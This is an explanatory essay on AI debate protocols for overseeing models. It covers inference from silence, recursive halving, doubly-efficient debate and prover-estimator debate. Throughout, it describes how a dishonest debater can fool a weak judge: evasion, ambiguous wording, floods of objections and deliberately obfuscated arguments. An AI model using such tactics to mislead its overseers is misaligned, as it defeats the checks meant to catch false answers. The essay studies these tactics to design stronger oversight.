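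A judge like this doesn't need Bob. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons well about strategy and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want. Competition isn't enough in general for a less sophisticated or less informed decision maker, but it can make up for these weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is encouraging for AI debate, where the judge is weak and the debaters' interests are completely opposed. If every fact helps one debater or the other, one of them will always want to bring it up.

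The unravelling result depends on the parties having the evidence. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied an arbitrator who has to decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can check what each party submits but not how much each party knows. Unravelling fails because a silent party may have no evidence to show. Shin found equilibria (combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by switching alone) where each side reports only the facts that help it. The arbitrator then follows a fairly simple rule that depends on how well informed the parties are likely to be.

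A standard model of this kind, named after the economist Ronald Dye, shows how much weaker the inference becomes. Suppose programs have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and Alice has proof of her score 75% of the time. If she is silent, the judge can't tell whether she has no proof or a bad score. In equilibrium, the judge's estimate for a silent claimant is 33, and Alice shows her proof only if her score is above that. Out of 100 claimants, on average 25 have no proof, with an average score of 50, and another 25 have proof of a score below 33, with an average of about 17. These two groups stay silent, and their combined average is 33. If 96% of claimants had proof, the estimate for a silent one would fall to 17, and if all of them did, it would fall to zero.

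Silence is also stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a later model of Shin's in which a manager receives evidence about the firm's projects at various times. The longer she reports nothing about a project, the more likely investors think it is that the project has failed. Something similar should hold for debates with several rounds. Under the word limit where Alice answers 45% of incorrect objections and 10% of correct ones, an objection left unanswered after a single turn is correct with probability 0.41. If she has three turns, each with the same independent chance of a reply, an objection still unanswered at the end is correct with probability 0.65.

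### Who was in a position to speak

If neither side mentions a piece of evidence, the judge has to consider which of them would have had it. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) analyzes this problem using the example of a patient who sues a physician. Both have the basic facts of the case. Each may also have access to a second file, but the court doesn't know who does.

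In their numerical example, one set of basic facts is 0.90 times as likely if the physician was careless as if he was careful. If the physician has the second file with probability 0.8 and the patient with probability 0.6, and neither produces it, this ratio rises to about 1.15. The physician would probably have produced the file if it had helped him, so he should lose. If the patient is more likely to have it, the ratio falls to 0.65. If both are equally likely to have it, their reasons for hiding it cancel out and the ratio stays at 0.90. The burden of proof therefore tends to fall on the better-informed party.

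In an AI debate, Alice often knows more than Bob about how she reached her answer, so the judge has reason to read more into her silence than into his. When a single model plays both roles, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the two sides know roughly the same general facts. On this account, if neither side mentions a relevant theorem, the judge probably shouldn't conclude much about which side it would have helped.

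Demougin and Fluet also show that two opposite readings of silence can each be correct, given how physicians behave under the court's rule. Suppose it costs the physician something to produce the second file. If the court will find against him on the basic facts alone, he'll produce the file whenever it helps him, so a physician who doesn't produce it was probably careless. If the court won't find against him on those facts, he has no reason to pay for the file, so the court can infer nothing from his silence.

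Alice might ignore an objection because she expects the judge to ignore it. A protocol can make her silence informative by announcing in advance that it will count. This only works if she has room to reply and a false reply is likely to fail. The economists secure the second condition by assuming that nobody can fake evidence.

Silence is less informative when the judge can only accept or reject. In the ten-test example, suppose every score from zero to ten is equally likely and the judge accepts any program expected to pass more than four tests. If Alice stays silent, her program's expected score is five, so the judge could accept it. Alice then has no reason to show her results, because even a perfect score would only get her program accepted. The judge therefore accepts even programs that passed no tests. If the judge instead assumes the worst about silence, Alice will show her results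 whenever her program passed five or more tests, and the judge will reject it otherwise. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that both outcomes are equilibria, so whether the judge sees the evidence depends on how the judge treats silence by default.

### A judge who can hear only a few arguments

Silence is harder to interpret when the debaters have more to say than the judge has time to hear. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) looked for the best rules for such a debate. In their model, five facts of equal weight each support one side or the other, and the side with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but the judge can hear only two arguments in total.

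The five facts could turn out in 32 ways. The best possible rule gives the wrong verdict in 4 of them if a single debater presents both arguments, 5 if the two sides present one argument each at the same time, and 3 if one side speaks and the other then replies.

The best rule for a reply limits which facts can answer which. If the first debater cites fact 1, for example, the second wins only by citing fact 2. He loses if he cites fact 3, even though it is worth just as much, because he would have cited fact 2 if it had supported him. The listener can therefore infer from his silence about fact 2 that it favours his opponent, as fact 1 does. With both facts in his favour, the opponent is 75% likely to have a majority.

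People seem to reason somewhat like this without being taught to. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine an opponent who argues that education has got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with one city where it had improved, and half of the 38 chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. In another question, an expert's report on Tuesday's television favours the opponent's channel, and 69% of 58 students would reply with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant reply as an admission that the nearer one wasn't available. They call the experiments preliminary. Their optimal rule would be hard to use in practice because it depends on an arbitrary list of which fact answers which. A simpler rule that only required a reply from the same part of the world would give 7 wrong verdicts.

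They briefly mention a much better procedure that closely resembles AI debate. The first debater names three facts that he claims support him, and the second wins if and only if he proves that one of them doesn't. This gives no wrong verdicts, and the listener never has to check more than one fact. Unlike the other rules, it lets the first debater make claims without proving them, and the listener can believe those claims only because of the second debater's silence. The second debater knows all five facts and can prove any of them, so he is silent only when all three named facts support the first debater.

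Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a judge who draws no conclusions from silence. In their model, the world consists of a long list of facts, and each debater truthfully reveals N of them. The judge updates correctly on the revealed facts but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets it right, but if it depends on N + 1, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

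Suppose Alice's claim is true only if six facts all hold, and she can reveal five. If the judge initially gave each fact a 1% chance, after hearing five of them the judge still thinks the claim is 99% likely to be false. Bob can use his turns to talk about something other than the sixth fact. A judge who considered Bob's silence about it would do better, because if the sixth fact were false, Bob could have won by saying so.

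But drawing inferences from silence can also mislead the judge. Kovařík and Carey describe a tactic in which the dishonest debater reveals a real but harmless problem with a true claim. The judge's belief in the claim drops to zero until the honest debater reveals another fact that resolves the problem. The dishonest debater can repeat this with further problems, each of which may take several turns to explain. If the honest debater runs out of turns, a judge who assumes she would have answered if she could will reject the true claim.

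They also consider facts that are independent pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds by some amount. Suppose the odds on Alice's claim start out even. She has ten facts that each double them, and Bob has two that each divide them by four. All the evidence together would put the odds at 64 to 1 in her favour, but if each side can reveal only two facts, the odds end up 4 to 1 against her. If debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can infer that each of Alice's remaining facts at most doubles the odds. Eight doublings could still turn 4 to 1 against her into 64 to 1 in her favour, so a judge who knows that eight facts remain also knows that the verdict could be wrong.

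For protocols in general, Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters swap speaking order. If it changes a lot, the debate probably doesn't track the truth very well.

### Dropped arguments and floods of objections

Competitive debaters call an unanswered argument "dropped", and in some formats, such as American policy debate, judges commonly treat it as conceded. This convention keeps judges from deciding the round on their own opinions. Inferring a concession from silence is also fairly reasonable, because both teams know the convention, have equal time and practise answering everything. Many judges still want the dropped argument to have included a reason.

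The convention rewards teams for making more arguments than their opponents can answer, and policy debaters are known for speaking extremely fast. Outside competitions, people call this tactic the Gish gallop, after the creationist Duane Gish. It works because an objection is usually shorter than its answer. Suppose Bob and Alice have 150 words each, and Bob needs 10 words to raise an objection while Alice needs 30 to answer one. Bob can raise 15 objections, but Alice can answer only 5. The other 10 will go unanswered whether her claim is true or false, so the judge can't infer anything from the number of unanswered objections. The judge might learn more from which objections she answered, since she would presumably answer the most damaging ones first if she could.

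One remedy is to cap the number of objections. If Bob can raise only five, Alice can answer them all, and her silence about any of them becomes suspicious again. The cap does little harm if the claim has one fatal flaw that Bob knows about, because he will put it first. It does more harm when a claim is bad because of many small problems, since Bob is then in the position of the debater who had ten modest facts and could reveal only two. The protocol could instead give Alice another 30 words for every objection, but then the judge has more to read.

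Another remedy is to penalize objections that fail. Suppose Bob gains 1 point for each objection the judge upholds and loses 0.25 for each one the judge rejects. If p is the probability that the judge will uphold an objection, it is worth raising when p > 0.25(1 − p), or p > 0.2. If the penalty eliminates Bob's worst objections and so raises the share that are correct from 5% to 30%, the chance that an unanswered objection is correct rises from 0.30 to 0.77, as in the table.

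The point deduction does not stop a flood of objections if the judge upholds every unanswered one. When Alice can answer only a third of them, an objection Bob knows is wrong still succeeds two times out of three and gains him about 0.58 points on average. For the deduction to work, the judge has to check at least some of the objections Alice left unanswered.

Charging Bob also makes his silence less informative, because he'll keep quiet about real flaws that he isn't sure of. In the earlier example, his silence lowered the probability that the claim was false to 0.09. If the charge led him to report 50% of false claims instead of 80%, and to raise false alarms on 2% of true claims instead of 10%, his silence would lower that probability only to 0.18.

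The judge could also intervene during the debate. Demougin and Fluet consider a court that announces, before the parties finish, how it will rule if nobody brings more evidence. They find that this removes the bad equilibrium in their model, where the defendant stays silent because silence is safe. In a debate with 15 objections, the judge could pick the two or three that seem most serious and tell Alice that she will lose if she doesn't answer them. She would then have a clear reason to reply and enough space to answer those few. The judge would still have to recognise which objections are serious, and Bob would have an incentive to make all of them sound serious.

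## Protocols in which unchallenged claims stand

If the judge can't tell which of Bob's fifteen objections is serious, the protocol can make Bob choose one. In several designs, Alice breaks her claim into parts, Bob disputes one part, and the judge treats the others as true for the rest of the debate. This gives Bob something like a burden of production, except that he has to say where the error is instead of producing evidence. If he can't, Alice's claim usually stands.

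### Following an error down a tree

Irving and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2018 by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number.

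| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 isn't | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and rejects Alice's claim, after four small additions and one test.

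One test is enough because if a total is wrong but equals the sum of its two reported halves, at least one half must be wrong. Bob can therefore pick a wrong half at each step until he reaches a single number. If the total is right and Alice reports the true counts, both halves are always right and no choice helps Bob. Alice has to commit to both halves before Bob chooses. Otherwise, she could put the error in the half he didn't pick.

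Doubling the range adds only one round. For the numbers up to 2^100, about 10^30, the judge does 100 additions and tests one number. The debaters must do far more work, and Irving and colleagues assume they have unlimited computing power. The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single step.

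The judge never checks the parts that Bob doesn't dispute. If he had disputed the range from 1 to 8, where Alice's count was right, she would have won with a false total. She can also lose with a true total if she says there are six primes, five in the first half and one in the second. Both parts are then wrong, and Bob wins by disputing either. So an honest claimant is sure to win only if she also gets the details right.

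The rule can also bind an objector. Irving and colleagues imagine an objector who says a lemma is the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. By calling it the first, the objector accepts everything before it and can't object to an earlier lemma if this one turns out to be sound.

### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

Arguments in ordinary language don't split into parts as neatly as sums do. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to make debate between people work in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't reach that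 accuracy, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour.

The dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Barnes and colleagues therefore required every argument to consist of two to four explicit claims. The opponent objects to a particular claim, or to the step from the claims to the conclusion. The debater who made the argument can either challenge the objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of the argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

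Dishonest debaters also gained by choosing the framework. They could break a problem down misleadingly and then say only true things within that framework, while the honest debater spent the debate attacking their case. Under the new rules, both debaters present an argument at the same time and each attacks the other's. The team hadn't decided which challenged objection should go forward when there were several, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater pick.

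The more precise format exposed another evasion. A debater could use a phrase with two meanings, one that made the claim true and another that made the conclusion follow from it. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If the range excludes 5, the count of two is wrong because 7 is the only prime in it. If the range includes 5, the count is right, but 5 is also among the numbers up to 5 and gets counted twice. The dishonest debater can answer either objection by claiming to have meant the other range.

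Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part will be attacked next, so it can't adjust its definition in response. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the part they make false. If they vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily do this with language models by running the same model again without the later messages. People can't be copied, so the team suggested substitutes such as replaying the debate from an earlier point or using a teammate who hasn't seen the later rounds.

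In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose answers have a proof that may be exponentially long. The team found it promising in practice but hadn't shown that it was reliable. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because it rewards debaters for being unpredictable to one copy of themselves while coordinating with others.

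Barnes and colleagues were also unsure about the default outcome. The judge had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so a claim that both accepted counted as true. If the debate ended early because nobody was challenging any objection, the judge was to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that no other claim had an obvious flaw. They were fairly sure this inference was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that offers a better chance, and an honest debater has a reason to challenge it only if challenging is better than conceding. The right inference therefore depends on how debaters decide when to object, which they do by predicting what the judge will infer.

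### Doubly-efficient debate

The halving method also fails when the steps involve chance. If Alice simulates a hundred coin flips and reports a hundred heads, each flip is possible, so Bob has no single step to dispute. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. It matters for AI debate because human judgments are also a little random. Raters disagree, and one person may answer the same question differently on different days.

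Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed a solution in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They call the debate doubly efficient because the judge does very little work and an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. However, the method covers only reasoning that a person could in principle check in full.

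When the steps involve no chance, Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks only that step. If it is correct, Alice wins. For example, if Alice claimed that her median program was exact on some list of very large numbers, Bob would have to point to the operation that rounds them, since a general remark about precision would not be enough.

The version for uncertain judgments has more parts. Alice claims that a certain procedure, which may consult human judgment many times, would answer yes with a probability of at least 2/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, where one instruction is to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its method. The debate goes through the procedure one step at a time:

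1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given the earlier results it depends on. For one study, she might say there is a 0.75 chance that a person would call its method clearly flawed.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using copies of the debaters that can't communicate. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the step counts as yes. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if the study were flawed.
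4. Bob may abort, and he is supposed to do so if Alice's probability is wrong.

The sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can choose the outcome. Alice can no longer report a hundred heads, because she controls only the stated probability of heads.

If Bob aborts, the judge checks only the disputed step. The judge asks human raters the question many times and compares the share who say yes with Alice's 0.75. If the two are close enough, Alice wins the whole debate, and otherwise Bob does. Alice only has to predict how people would judge the study, so the raters don't have to establish whether it really is flawed. Aborting is a serious risk for Bob, because Alice wins if she described the disputed step accurately, even if the finished procedure would have answered no.

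If Bob never aborts, the judge accepts that Alice followed the procedure. The judge's verdict is then the final bit of the computation, so Alice wins if that bit is yes and loses otherwise. If the true probability of yes is exactly 2/3 and Bob never aborts, even an honest Alice loses about a third of the time.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that an honest claimant wins at least 60% of debates when the claim is true, and that a claimant facing an honest objector wins at most 40% when it is false. If each debate is right 60% of the time, taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises that to about 98%.

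The protocol works this way in training, when the judge can consult people. For a system already in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without human feedback and trusting Alice's output unless Bob aborts or points out a flaw. At that stage, nobody checks whether Bob was right to stay silent.

### How much a small error can matter

Bob can't usefully object to very small errors, because the judge's sample isn't precise enough to confirm them. Alice could therefore misstate her probability slightly at every step, and each claim would stand. Over a long computation, these errors could add up to a different answer.

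Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgments. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing every judgment's probability by at most some amount changes the probability of a final yes by less than K times that amount.

Suppose a procedure picks one of 100 questions at random, asks a person, and reports the reply. If the chance of a yes falls by 0.01 on every question, the chance of a final yes also falls by 0.01, so K is about 1. Suppose instead that the procedure asks all 100 questions and answers yes only if every reply is yes. If the chance of a yes on each question falls from 1 to 0.99, the chance of a final yes falls from 1 to 0.37, so K must be at least 63.

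The number of samples the judge needs grows with K². If K doubles, an error half as large can distort the result as much, so the judge needs four times as many samples to measure the disputed probability twice as precisely. The length of the computation affects the number of samples only through K. But K can grow as fast as the number of steps in the computation, and the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

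The constants are also very large. By the paper's formula, when K is 1, the judge must estimate the disputed probability to within about 1/600, which takes roughly 20 million samples. When K is 10, the number of samples rises to 2 billion. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. In any case, the theorem describes how the number of samples grows, and the printed numbers can't be used to plan how many raters to hire.

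### Checking rented computers

Settling a long computation by checking one disputed step is an older idea than AI debate. Ran Canetti and colleagues developed it in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) for people who rent computing power from companies they don't trust. *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchains, describes the method. A client sends the same job to two servers. If they return the same result, the client accepts it at once. Otherwise, it asks both for short fingerprints of their intermediate states and repeatedly halves the computation until it finds a single instruction on which they disagree. The client then runs that instruction itself and accepts the answer of the server that got it right.

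Canetti and colleagues built a prototype of this, called Quin, for Windows programs and found it efficient on real cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of the protocols from this line of research is in commercial use, with competing agents who have their own interests. Some blockchain systems go further and require a second answer only if somebody challenges the first. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that one party posts a result and honest parties have a limited time to challenge it. In the simplest version, a challenge makes the blockchain redo the entire computation.

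The guarantee requires at least one honest server, and the servers must not collude. This is reasonable to assume of two rival companies with different machines, but less so of two copies of a language model, which may agree because they share a mistake. The client can also run the last instruction exactly, whereas the last step of an AI debate may be a question that humans judge unreliably.

### How little the judge has to read

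In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, counting bits of both the question and the transcript.

Their main tool is the protocol in which Bob points to an error, applied to a circuit, a computation made of simple gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then accepts her computation, names a gate whose output he says doesn't follow from its inputs, or points to the final output if it goes against her. If he names a gate, the judge reads its name and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, and Alice wins if the gate is correct. With a million gates, the name takes about 20 bits and the values take 3, so the judge reads about 23 bits of a million-bit transcript.

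The same trick applies to the judging. If a judge would have to do a long calculation on the finished transcript, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the problems a judge can decide by reading a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. They also show that if the answer depends on every bit of a question, the number of bits the judge must read is at least about the logarithm of the question's length, and that choosing which bits to read at random hardly reduces this number.

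These results show savings in reading time, but they don't count the debaters' work. Alice's transcript is as long as the computation, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems whether the savings hold when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, and when the debate depends on human values. They also don't know whether debates between real language models show the same pattern.

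### An able and willing objector

All these protocols depend on Bob to challenge Alice's false claims. Irving and colleagues warned that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same model for both roles makes them equally strong, but both can still be too weak for the question.

Bob also has to know where the error is, which is harder than knowing that there is one. In a debate with 20 rounds of halving and a single false leaf, an objector who guesses has about one chance in a million of reaching it. If Bob picks the faulty half 95% of the time, he reaches the false leaf 36% of the time, and at 99% he reaches it 82% of the time. He can avoid these repeated choices by pointing straight to the error, but he still has to find it. Elizabeth Barnes met this problem while playing both sides of a physics debate.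 She was fairly sure that an argument using Bernoulli's principle was wrong, but in the honest role she couldn't say which part. Under the rules her team was using, the argument stood. Dishonest debaters can exploit this difficulty by building obfuscated arguments.

A debater that can challenge false claims may also stop doing so. Irving and colleagues describe a training cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They suggest training against a pool of earlier opponents, which might prevent this.

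Rewards can discourage objections too. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski proposes scoring each argument separately. A debater gains 1 point for an argument that seems to defeat the opponent's last one, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no more points, so one caught in a lie has less reason to keep lying. But suppose Bob has a 60% chance of convincing the judge that Alice is wrong and a 35% chance of losing to her next reply. His expected gain from objecting is 0.6 points and his expected loss is 0.7, so he does better by keeping quiet. In a zero-sum game, he would have nothing to lose by objecting. Demski acknowledges that if refuting lies is hard enough that opponents mostly don't try, debaters can lie freely.

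Demski's main objection is that the 2018 protocol reaches its full power only if the judge takes claims about huge computations "as true until proven otherwise", on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. He finds it strange to ask this of a person. When Alice says that there are 10^28 primes in some range, the judge has no reason to believe her except that Bob chose to dispute a different range. Demski would rather have the judge assess every claim on its merits, but debate then settles only problems in NP, where the judge can check an answer directly. In the primes example, a judge who won't take Alice's count on trust has to count the primes in that range.

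Barnes and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the judge's assumption doesn't need to be true. If judges who make it favour honest debaters over every kind of dishonest one, then the best strategy is to be honest, however those judges would rule between two liars. This seems right for debaters that play perfectly, but it is less reassuring during training, when both debaters may be wrong and the judge still accepts whatever they agree on. Barnes and colleagues also worry that if judges reliably reward only complete honesty, a model that becomes slightly less dishonest may get no credit for it, and so may never learn to win honestly.

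Demski's complaint is therefore strongest when people use the verdict to judge a particular answer, because they then depend on Bob being able and willing to report errors.

It may be possible to do without Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made two systems compete in 2023 because the standard methods for checking a single untrusted computer fail when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless presents protocols for such computations with one system and no objector. These protocols need other assumptions in place of an honest opponent. According to Li and colleagues, recent single-system protocols of this kind require either that the black box has a special algebraic structure, which human judgment is unlikely to have, or that the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's replies are wrong.

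## Protocols in which the claimant must show the argument is robust

When a protocol accepts unchallenged claims by default, Alice can win with a false claim if Bob can't find the error. She may be able to arrange her argument so that nobody can find the error, although both debaters know it is there. Some newer protocols therefore change the default outcome. If neither debater can locate an error, Alice loses unless her argument would still hold with a few errors in its parts.

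### Obfuscated arguments

Theorists already knew that a debater with limited computing power might miss an error. In 2020, the OpenAI team that ran the physics debates reported that people could deliberately make arguments in ordinary language that had this effect. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they used.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Alice claims that a number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a way to find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is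 wrong about at least one range, but to say which he would have to find a factor. He picks a range, Alice divides it again, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

This example might not fool a judge, because Bob can explain why factors are so hard to find. The OpenAI team also had a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that might equally well be true or false. She then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. She defends each assertion in the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false, so a judge who checks one at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time.

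If unrefuted claims stand, this argument wins unless Bob makes a very lucky guess. The judge could instead believe Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere, but Bob can say that about any long argument. A true argument may also have a thousand steps, and the judge would have to check most of them to tell that none is false.

Another solution is to make Alice prove every step. She can't hide an error that way, but she'll also lose when defending many true claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge, even when the version AI systems can judge is short. Doubly-efficient debate has this limitation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if Alice had written a large change to a software product, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any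 plausible criticism in advance.

### Prover-estimator debate

The solution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose is to let Bob be unsure. He no longer has to say which part of the argument is wrong. He says how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are off. They call this prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. It works as follows:

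1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
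4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into a yes or no for the whole claim. If Alice said that his earlier estimate was too low, she gains when the answer is yes and loses when it is no, in proportion to how far the estimate was from that answer. If she said it was too high, the signs are reversed.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
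6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he says that a claim is 30% likely and Alice says that this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim is 90% likely, she gains 0.6 on average, before any scaling. Bob can avoid this loss by keeping his estimates consistent, but if they are consistently wrong, the human judgment at the end will reveal the error. The rewards also grow from level to level, so the last one counts most.

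Suppose that Alice's claim requires ten subclaims to be true, that exactly one is false, and that neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice has to pick one subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low, but she can't expect to gain from either answer unless she can find the false subclaim herself. If she says 90% is too low, for example, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages out to zero.

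Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for every kind of false argument, in the sense that whatever strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can keep her from profiting by it. This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice. Their proof starts with a Bob who knows nothing, corrects his estimates whenever Alice could exploit them, and shows that he soon needs no more corrections. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the right answers, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but training would still have to find him. The bound on his size also grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per step.

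*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers. Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked on the OpenAI experiments, replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. One reason for caution is that the way the protocol protects the judge from obfuscated lies also makes it reject some true claims.

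### Why an honest claimant needs stability

Bob can use the same estimates dishonestly. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true. Bob says the claim is certainly false and one of the ten subclaims must be wrong, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. When she picks a subclaim, his estimate is only 0.1 away from the truth. If that subclaim also depends on ten others, he can do the same and be off by only 0.01, then by 0.001 one level further down. By the time a person judges the matter, Alice gains almost nothing from being right.

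An honest Bob would give the same estimates if one of her subclaims were false. To be sure of a good reward for a true claim, Alice needs an argument in which Bob can't hide a large error behind many small ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. For the claim with ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, because each answer can be wrong just 10% of the time while one of the ten is always wrong.

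Suppose instead that every step is 4-stable and that the debate has three levels. If Bob lies about the whole claim, he must either be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim or contradict himself. The rewards grow fourfold at each level to make up for the shrinking errors. If Bob says that a true claim is certainly false, he gains 1/256 at the start and loses at least 1/64 later. An honest Alice can therefore expect a payoff of at least 1/256, whatever Bob does.

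A well-trained Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average payoff to 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an allowance that shrinks as Bob gets larger. If she answers 80% of the questions correctly, the limit before the allowance is about 0.0031 instead of 0.0039. In principle, developers could tell from her average payoff whether training had worked, but they would need a great many debates to measure such a small difference.

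This upper limit doesn't depend on stability. If developers wrongly believe that Alice's arguments are stable, she'll lose when she defends some true claims, but she won't gain from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

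### Testing the argument's sensitivity directly

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol in 2026. Li and colleagues noticed that stability is the same thing as a quantity that computer scientists already knew, called fractional block sensitivity. Bob can calculate it from Alice's answers without knowing whether any of them is true. Each round of their protocol goes like this:

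1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer, true or false, for each.
2. She loses at once if the judge can't easily confirm that answers to these subclaims would settle the claim.
3. She loses at once if her stated answers don't lead to the overall answer she gave.
4. Bob calculates how sensitive the overall answer is to mistakes in her stated answers. She loses at once if the sensitivity is above a limit ρ, which everyone knows in advance.
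5. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, a person judges the subclaim the debaters have reached. Alice wins the debate if her answer matches the person's, and otherwise Bob wins.

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the overall answer. Bob gives each subclaim i a nonnegative weight tᵢ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, choosing the weights to make their total as small as possible. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total.

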